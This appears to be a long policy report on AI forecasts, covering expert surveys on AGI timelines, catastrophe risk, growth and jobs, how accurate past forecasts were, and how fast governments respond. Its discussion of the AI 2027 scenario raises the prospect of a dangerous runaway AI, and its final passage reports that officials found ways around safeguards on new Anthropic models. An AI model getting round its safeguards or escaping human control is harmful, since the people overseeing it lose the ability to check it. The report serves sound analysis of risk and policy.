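The April survey also asked about AGI, which the panel defines more strictly than most people do. A commercially available system has to outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. It can cost up to five times as much as the human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by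 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but expected it in 2047.

Since those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, they make it look closer than the experts think it is. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with the overall chance reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximations, because medians don't combine exactly. A finance ministry that wanted to be ready by the time the chance reaches 20% would have about thirteen years.

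Oddly, this forecast is later than the 2047 forecast from AI Impacts's 2023 survey for high-level machine intelligence, which is a harder milestone because it includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The two surveys had different respondents and used different methods to combine their answers, which could account for several years of the difference. The panel also has to agree that AGI exists, so if experts argue for five years over whether a system qualifies, as they well might, the recorded date will be five years late. The requirement to cover every occupation could also delay the date, because a single profession that is hard to automate could hold it up long after most office workers had felt the consequences.

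The panel's views are still far from those of Christiano, who thinks superintelligence could well arrive within a year. Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predicted much slower progress than company leaders had warned of. A government that relied on the median expert would prepare much more slowly than one that relied on the companies.

Asked about the next twenty years in the United States, 73% of the panel's experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, and 58% thought it would make them better at making difficult decisions. Only 37% of the public expected better decisions, and 39% expected worse ones. If the experts are right, officials may be able to respond faster.

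### Catastrophes and benefits

In May and June 2026, the panel forecast risks from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as anything that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The next survey, in June and July, covered health, wealth and happiness, and the institute published the results as *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Both surveys included separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

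| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

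Rapid progress raises the forecast risk of catastrophe about fivefold over the longer periods and more than tenfold by 2030. In their written comments, experts who were optimistic about the outcome and those who were pessimistic both explained that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, which is essentially the argument that early systems show the coming problems in mild form.

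The panel does expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts thought that if such an event happens, it is as likely as not to happen by 2035. That puts the overall chance by 2035 at about 31%, so any such warning may well not come until after 2030, when the rapid scenario would already have arrived. Panellists most often expected the event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. They also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

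The exact estimates of catastrophe risk deserve little trust. Bouchard points to a 2023 survey by the same institute in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. People are bad at putting numbers on rare events. The difference between the two columns is probably more reliable than either one, because both come from the same people answering in the same format. Even so, a deliberate slowdown may not reduce the risk by the same amount. Unlike a slowdown that happens because the methods stop working, a deliberate one requires companies to hold back methods that do work, and somebody may steal or rediscover them.

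The table also shows why speed is hard to give up. Rapid progress would save about 1.1 million lives a year from three diseases by 2050, but it would also add four percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe by then. A catastrophe would kill at least 800 million of the eight billion people alive, so the added risk equals at least 32 million expected deaths, about as many as the lives saved in 29 years. However, those three diseases are only a small part of the benefit. An extra ten years of life would be worth far more than the malaria treatments if people everywhere got it, not only Americans. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how widely the gains spread, and many panellists doubted that they would spread far. Under rapid progress, the median expert expected annual growth in 2050 to reach 5% in advanced economies, more than twice the recent rate, but to stay close to 6% in developing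 countries, about the same as in the 2000s.

Panellists expected life satisfaction to barely change. The world average was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whether AI progress was slow or fast. Under rapid progress, the experts also saw roughly a one in four chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040, because AI would strengthen surveillance and censorship. That would damage some of the institutions that are supposed to adapt to AI.

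### What economists expect of rapid progress

Karger and colleagues studied the economy in more depth between October 2025 and February 2026. They contacted 4,866 experts and kept the answers of 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry and 25 policy researchers. They also used answers from 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to experienced and North American respondents.

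The survey asked for two forecasts that people usually treat as one. Participants first gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for 2030. They then forecast growth, employment and inequality in the United States, both overall and assuming a given scenario had come true. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Because these answers are probabilities, they are a better guide to expert opinion than the panel's 23%.

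Growth was about 2.4% a year when the survey began. The table shows the median forecasts for a generation later. Respondents saw a 10% chance of an outcome below each range and a 10% chance of one above it.

| Group | Growth in 2045–49, overall | Growth in 2045–49, if rapid | Range, if rapid | Share of adults in the labour force in 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% | 55.0% |
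| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% | 57.7% |

At 3.5% a year the economy doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. The United States grew slightly faster than 3.5% a year between 1951 and 1973. The median economist gave a one in ten chance that growth would exceed 7%. Even at 7%, the economy would take about ten years to double, much longer than the four-year doubling that Christiano called a slow takeoff.

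The effects on work would be larger. About 62% of American adults now have a job or are looking for one. The median economist expected this to fall to about 58% by 2050 even without rapid AI progress, mostly because the population is ageing, and to 55% with it. Karger and colleagues attribute around 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid scenario. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth in that scenario, up from 71% in 2023. These forecasts were very uncertain. Pooled together, they implied about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050, which would mean that tens of millions of people had stopped working.

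These growth forecasts are surprisingly low given the scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 at no greater cost. Two decades later, the economy would still be growing no faster than it did under Eisenhower and Kennedy. In their written answers, economists mostly cited slow diffusion, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity figures. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars and possible unrest if many people lost their jobs. Other economists find this too cautious. Erdil and Besiroglu, whom Karger and colleagues cite, see about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if somebody builds AI that can broadly replace human labour.

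### Where economists disagree

Karger and colleagues found that long-run forecasts differ more because of disagreement about what a given level of AI would do than because of disagreement about the pace of AI progress. They split the variation in the forecasts into a part due to each. They were testing a claim by the economist Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that economists disagree about what to expect from AI mostly because they disagree about how quickly it will improve.

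A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose two economists both expect 3.5% growth if progress is rapid and 2.5% otherwise. If one puts the chance of rapid progress at 10% and the other at 30%, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.2 percentage points. Now suppose two economists agree that the chance is 14%, but one expects rapid progress to bring 2% growth and the other 7%. If they expect the same growth without rapid progress, their overall forecasts differ by 0.7 points.

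Better benchmarks will therefore do little to resolve economists' disagreement. Even if the Epoch index and METR's time horizon showed beyond doubt that the rapid scenario had arrived, economists would still disagree about whether growth would be 2% or 7%. Evidence about adoption would help more, such as how many firms have reorganised their work around AI and how their output and staffing changed as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor have long said that capability and impact are separate questions, and the economists' answers support this. But the answers do not establish that the impact will be slow, since some of these economists expect a large effect.

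The study covers only economic growth, work and wealth, where thousands of firms have to act before AI's effects show up in the statistics. For cyberattacks and engineered diseases, the main point of debate may still be how fast AI capabilities improve.

Some plans depend less than others on how fast AI improves. When economists ranked occupations by expected growth to 2030, assuming rapid progress hardly changed the order, though the sample was small. They expected care workers and health professionals to grow most, and clerks, machine operators and assemblers to grow least. A training agency could therefore start moving clerks towards nursing without first forecasting the pace of AI. It would find it harder to decide how many to train, because forecasts of demand differ. Economists expected care and service work to reach 57% of the labour force by 2050 after rapid progress, while the public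 expected 42%, which would be a decline.

About 72% of economists supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37% supported a universal basic income, and 14% supported a government job guarantee. The public supported all three. Most of these economists expect the economy to change over decades, and retraining suits that pace. But retraining is among the slowest responses a society can make, so it would help least in the rapid scenario, where the economists were least sure what would happen.

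## How accurate the forecasts have been

It is too early to check experts' predictions for 2050, but forecasters have also predicted benchmark scores, company revenue and public opinion for dates that have now passed. Most underestimated the benchmark scores, and their record on AI's effects on society is mixed.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on a particular danger, such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. They finished just before ChatGPT appeared. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

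| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same advances in language models helped with all four questions, so it is fairer to treat these results as one large surprise that both groups failed to predict, with the superforecasters further off. If the questions had been independent, the results would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'.

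Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, so forecasts of little change were usually more accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about two climate technologies, which suggests they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

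Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Scores on the MATH benchmark rose so fast that they reached the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible. Machine learning researchers had adjusted their forecasts by the second year, but superforecasters continued to expect too little progress.

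### Forecasts that the expert panel made too low

The institute's newer expert panel has had similar difficulties. The table includes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members.

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | Median expert, late 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
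| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd, August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Median expert, April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

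Few panellists expected AI to saturate FrontierMath so soon. *Introducing LEAP* reports that only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted this would happen by the end of 2030.

The time-horizon forecast suggests that experts went wrong by expecting an older, slower trend to continue. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best 80% horizon was about an hour and a half. Doubling every seven months, METR's older trend, would have raised it to 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is what the median expert predicted. Doubling every four months would have raised it to 6.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published the result of 3 hours 6 minutes, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, before the survey closed.

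The same experts gave AI an even chance of managing eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030, but the old seven-month trend would reach that level in 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028, so superforecasters do not always expect slower progress than experts do.

Todd explains his own early misses in much the same way. At the start of 2025, nobody could tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains on hard benchmarks. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much underlying progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that seems stuck near zero may be about to climb.

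The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report pointed out that 33% meant solving 5 problems out of 15. The previous best models had solved only one each, but three between them. The top score jumped from 7% to 33%, while the number of problems that at least one model could solve rose only from three to five. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025. The set of problems changes over time, which may account for the difference.

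### The problem expected in 2054

The largest miss is in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

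Later forecasts were closer, but still look low. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 the panel's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd put the chance by December 2027 at 7%, which he now calls "woefully off".

Events forecast at 10% should happen one time in ten, so a forecast of 10% is not wrong just because the event happens. The panellists' reasons are more informative. Those who gave low probabilities often argued that people had solved only one of the seven prize problems in 25 years, and that the rest needed conceptual breakthroughs beyond current AI. But the rate at which people solve problems is a poor guide once machines are working on them too. Panellists who gave high probabilities pointed to AI's Olympiad medals and to a statement by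 the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. The sceptical panellists tended to ignore or dismiss such statements.

Some panellists' forecasts depended on the prize's rules as well as on AI's mathematical ability. At least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award of the prize, so they thought a date of 2027 or even 2030 nearly impossible however good AI became. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), where the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035, has a similar problem. It requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result, so the question could resolve years after the AI finds the solution.

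### The pace of AI 2027

In October 2026 Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. He judged company leaders slightly too optimistic, because things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd chose which forecasts to review, so his ranking is an informed judgement rather than a formal score.

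He considers *AI 2027*, the scenario of a runaway feedback loop in AI research, one of the most accurate forecasts. Its creators have been grading it by comparing actual progress with the scenario's pace. If a measure takes 16 months to make the progress the scenario expected in 12, they count that as 75% of the scenario's pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace in February at about 65%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

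That average covers large differences. Revenue grew faster than forecast. The scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. But scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, reached only 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with the 85% forecast. OpenAI's valuation also reached $500 billion about four months late. AI had sped up research less than the scenario assumed, partly because the scenario's creators now think the initial speed-up was smaller.

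The forecasters graded their own predictions, so they have an interest in the result, though they have published the predictions and outcomes in a spreadsheet. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the slow SWE-bench result, so some of the rise from 65% may not reflect faster progress. Averaging the individual predictions, instead of averaging by category first, would have raised the February figure from about 65% to 75%.

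Even the low end of the August range would give institutions only 13 more months. In the scenario, officials have to decide in October 2027, 30 months after publication, whether to stop using a dangerous AI. At 90% of the scenario's pace, they would face that decision in January 2028, and at 70%, in November 2028. These dates assume that progress stays at the same percentage of the scenario's pace, but much of the scenario's later progress depends on a feedback loop that may turn out weaker or stronger.

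The scenario described the course of events its creators thought most likely, not their median estimate. Eli Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, about three years later than in the story. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the project's median dates about a year and a half earlier for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work.

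### Forecasts that were about right or too high

People who already expected fast progress forecast AI benchmark results fairly accurately in 2025. Around the start of that year, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast year-end results, and 421 replied. Most had found the survey through X or the site's newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the researchers AI Impacts surveys. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual results.

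| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
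| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the one for SWE-bench was too high. The FrontierMath result is striking because Todd, months later, still expected only 32% by the end of 2026. Among the benchmarks, the forecast for Cybench was the furthest off. Some respondents had assumed that companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores, which might bring them more scrutiny.

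Even this group underestimated revenue. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still far below the $30.4 billion the companies reached.

The survey can't show whether its respondents are right about 2030. Respondents who expected machines to overtake people by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same in its tournament, where accuracy on the short-term questions barely correlated with people's views on long-term risk. A government therefore can't assume that the people who were right about last year's benchmarks are also right about catastrophe.

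Some older forecasts have also proved accurate. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and concluded that the researchers' forecasts had been "just right" overall.

Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. Todd, who predicted in March 2025 that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, counts this among his successes. This was fairly easy to get right, though, because anyone who predicts no change will be right every year until the change comes. The boom in revenue is consistent with a small effect on GDP, since the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July equals about a third of one percent of US GDP.

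Some well-known people have predicted faster progress than occurred. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed. Amodei had said AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk had predicted it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. Much earlier, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

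This record looks much worse than Todd's verdict that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, but the ledger counts predictions that come true a few months late as missed, just like those that never come true. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added at Anthropic, so Amodei was nearly right about his own company. Predictions about jobs may prove less accurate. In May 2025 he said that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. That period has not ended, but the panel's median expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030.

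The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The counts alone don't show whether this is a good record, because that depends on how likely each event seemed beforehand.

### Why early results favour the fast forecasters

Part of the apparent pattern arises because forecasts that are too slow can be proved wrong sooner than forecasts that are too fast. A forecast that AI will solve a great mathematical problem in 2054 could be proved too slow in 2026, but it cannot be proved too fast until after 2054. Similarly, if AI reaches a score in May that was predicted for the end of 2026, the forecast was clearly too low, but a forecast that was too high cannot be identified until the end of December. A list of errors compiled before the forecast dates have passed will therefore contain mostly forecasts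 that were too slow, even if forecasters err equally in both directions.

Forecasts for a fixed date that has passed avoid this problem, and their errors look milder. On AI Digest's five benchmarks for the end of 2025, the median forecast was clearly too low on two, slightly too high on one and nearly exact on two. The tournament's benchmark questions also avoid the problem, but both groups' forecasts on them were much too low. Forecasters did underestimate progress, at least those who did not already expect it to be rapid, but probably by less than a list of failed forecasts suggests.

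Todd's 18-month period is also short, and all of it falls within the acceleration that began in 2024. If progress had returned to its earlier rate, as it might have, the cautious forecasters would have been more accurate and Todd would have been too optimistic. People who write forecasting questions also tend to choose benchmarks that AI companies are working on, and performance on those is likely to improve faster than abilities that nobody measures.

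A forecaster who underestimates AI's progress on a benchmark, such as one in mathematics, could still be right about its effects on society, because new capabilities have to be put to use first. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, since capabilities build up faster than they are used. He expects driverless taxis to be nearly everywhere eventually, but companies have to introduce them city by city, under one set of regulations after another.

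The available measures of AI adoption are inconsistent. AI revenue grew faster than almost anyone predicted. Todd says that most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%, a smaller error than for revenue. Employment and GDP have barely changed, and the public is less worried about AI than AI Digest's respondents expected.

### Technology and politics

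Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the best AI forecasters earned their reputation by predicting technology and have a worse record on politics and culture. Its main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents. He also expected a surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological worlds, each with its own technology. The surge was smaller than he feared, and the split did not happen.

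*AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, shows the same pattern. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. The scenario's largest numerical error was about how many Americans would name AI as a major concern. Lifland and colleagues wonder whether they chose a bad measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier even though the survey results don't show it. That is plausible, because people who are worried about AI may still name the cost of living as the country's most important problem.

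Two scenarios with the same lead forecaster are weak evidence, and nobody has scored their political claims as carefully as benchmark forecasts. But there is good reason to expect politics to be harder to forecast than benchmarks. Forecasters can extend a benchmark's trend, and the tournament showed how hard it is to do better than that, but they have no comparable trend for whether the United States and China will negotiate or how voters will react to an accident. A few people can also change the question itself. For example, AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could persuade people to change their beliefs, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so the question was never resolved.

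This weakness matters because laws, budgets and treaties are political decisions. In the clearest cases so far, AI abilities arrived sooner than most forecasters expected, but public alarm and Chinese centralisation had not happened by the time the best forecasters of technology expected. If this continued, people relying on such forecasts would underestimate how far AI advances before governments act. However, Nardo thinks politics was inactive only until mid-2026, when Mythos drew attention to AI, and most of these forecasts date from before then.

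## How quickly institutions respond, and what experts expect of them

Most surveys about AI ask when machines will gain particular abilities. In spring 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, also asked experts whether institutions would keep up. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that only 5% of respondents expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep pace with AI, that more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and that more than 70% saw a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change.

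### What foreign policy experts expect

The 5% figure is a forecast for 2035. Respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order* judged how well "domestic institutions in different countries" would by then "have kept pace with AI capabilities", choosing one of five answers from "badly lagging" to "broadly keeping pace". The other 95% includes anyone who chose the middle answer, "neither lagging nor keeping pace". Respondents also had to give a single answer for regulators, courts and civic infrastructure in every country, so they could not indicate that they expected quick regulators but slow courts.

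The survey in Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* had 362 participants, whom CFR recruited by email from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes. About a third of them stopped before they reached the question about institutions, so the 5% is about a dozen people out of roughly 240. Of those who gave details about themselves, 84% lived in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Only 39% claimed good knowledge of the technical side of AI, while 73% claimed good knowledge of international relations. Knowing how governments behave is more useful for this question than knowing how to train a model, though few diplomats have run a regulator or a court. A better sample might have given 10% or 15%, but probably not a majority.

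The finding about fragmentation is less informative about speed, because the world would still count as fragmented if the United States, the European Union and China each had strict and timely rules of their own. Respondents placed a slider between 0 and 100, where one end meant that all major countries follow common, enforced rules and the other that each runs its own competing system. More than 80% placed it on the fragmented side of the middle.

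CFR's summary also overstates what respondents said about accidents. The questionnaire listed seven events, and respondents rated how much each would change their forecasts if it happened within three years. More than 70% thought a serious accident or a binding treaty would make governance more coherent. Respondents did not have to say which event was most likely. If cooperation depends on an accident, it could take a long time, since the Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts the chance of a major AI disaster by 2035 at only about 31%.

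Elon University surveyed a different group of experts between December 2025 and February 2026. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports that 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. Asked how resilient most people would be in adjusting to that role, 10% said very, 43% somewhat, 36% a little and 9% not at all. Many respondents wrote essays urging institutions to act, but the survey had no question about whether institutions would act in time. The university rightly calls the survey non-scientific, since it invited more than 4,000 people, let them pass the link on, and got 386 replies.

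The essays explain why experts disagree better than the percentages do. The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer expects people to adapt because they have "remarkable coping capabilities". Sam Lehman-Wilzig, who studies communication, expects a rough period in which AI's abilities grow faster than most people can adapt. Thierer's argument is based on how people have coped with past technologies, so its strength depends on how closely AI resembles those technologies.

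### When a government might block a model

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on AI risks, the panel gave even odds that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had thought a Mythos model too dangerous for general release. They also cited Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has allowed the European Commission to ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Panellists who expected a later date thought that voluntary restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it.

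The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models it had released that week. The order did not count as the event that the panel expected around 2030, because the models were already public. If officials had acted four days sooner, that event might have happened before the institute published the forecast. This doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, but it suggests that a government can move from doing nothing to blocking a model very quickly.

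Most American adults would welcome more restraint on AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

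In February, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found almost the same share, 63%. Pew let people say they were unsure, and 16% did, so the two polls are not strictly comparable. Still, opinion seems to have changed little over eight months of new models and hacking incidents.

Wide agreement does not put much pressure on a legislature if voters care more about other things. McGuire notes in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI did not appear in the polling firm Gallup's latest list of the country's most important problems. He expects it to be the leading issue of the 2028 presidential election, once people have felt its effects themselves. If he is right, federal AI law may have to wait until 2029.

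### How long responses have taken

Institutions have a more mixed record than *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) suggests. The paper starts from the view that most institutions, including governments, already can't keep up. The table gives the start and end of each interval because the first sign of a problem is often hard to date. The PHP row measures the time website owners had to install a fix before attackers were known to be using the flaws.

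| Response | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: first eight bans | Proposal, April 2021 | In force, February 2025 | 45 |
| EU AI Act: rules for general-purpose models | ChatGPT, November 2022 | In force, August 2025 | 32 |
| EU AI Act: fines under those rules | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Possible from August 2026 | 44 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses, such as hiring | Proposal, April 2021 | Due December 2027 | 79 |
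| EU AI Act: high-risk AI inside regulated products | Proposal, April 2021 | Due August 2028 | 87 |
| First technical standard for the AI Act | Request, May 2023 | Published October 2026 | 41 |
| EU law postponing the high-risk rules | Proposal, November 2025 | Final approval, June 2026 | 7 |
| US order on two Anthropic models | Release, 9 June 2026 | Order, 12 June 2026 | 0.1 |
| PHP security flaws | Fix, 21 October 2026 | Known attacks by 26 October | 0.2 at most |
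| Anthropic's and OpenAI's move to new encryption | Announcement, 5 December 2026 | Planned for the first half of 2027 | Up to 7 |

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The Parliament and the member states' governments added one during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The slow process helped, because a law passed in 2022 would have had no chapter covering ChatGPT, the most important AI product of that year. But the episode also shows how easily a law can become outdated if its drafters finish just before the technology changes.

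Passing the law took 39 months, and writing the technical standards for it is taking longer. Companies can show that they comply with the act by following these detailed standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the ones for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the others. The Commission has not yet asked them for standards on general-purpose models.

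Without the standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what the high-risk rules required. The EU therefore postponed the rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and judging credit, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Parliament approved them in mid-June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June.

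The EU passed the postponement in only seven months, so its procedures do not always take years. But a deadline was close, industry wanted the change, and a delay is much simpler to draft than a new set of duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. She objects that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay does not fix. Someone who thinks the act demands too little could also call the changes cosmetic.

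The postponement law also added a ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, the last of nine prohibited practices listed in the European Commission's *AI Act*. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about five months after final approval. DeepNude, an app that made fake nude pictures of women from ordinary photographs, had appeared seven and a half years earlier, in June 2019. Most of that time passed before anyone proposed the ban, so a faster legislative procedure would have saved little of it.

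### Emergency responses

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a Tuesday, and that Friday the US government barred all foreign nationals from accessing them, even those living in the United States. The order used existing export controls. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, writes that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards.

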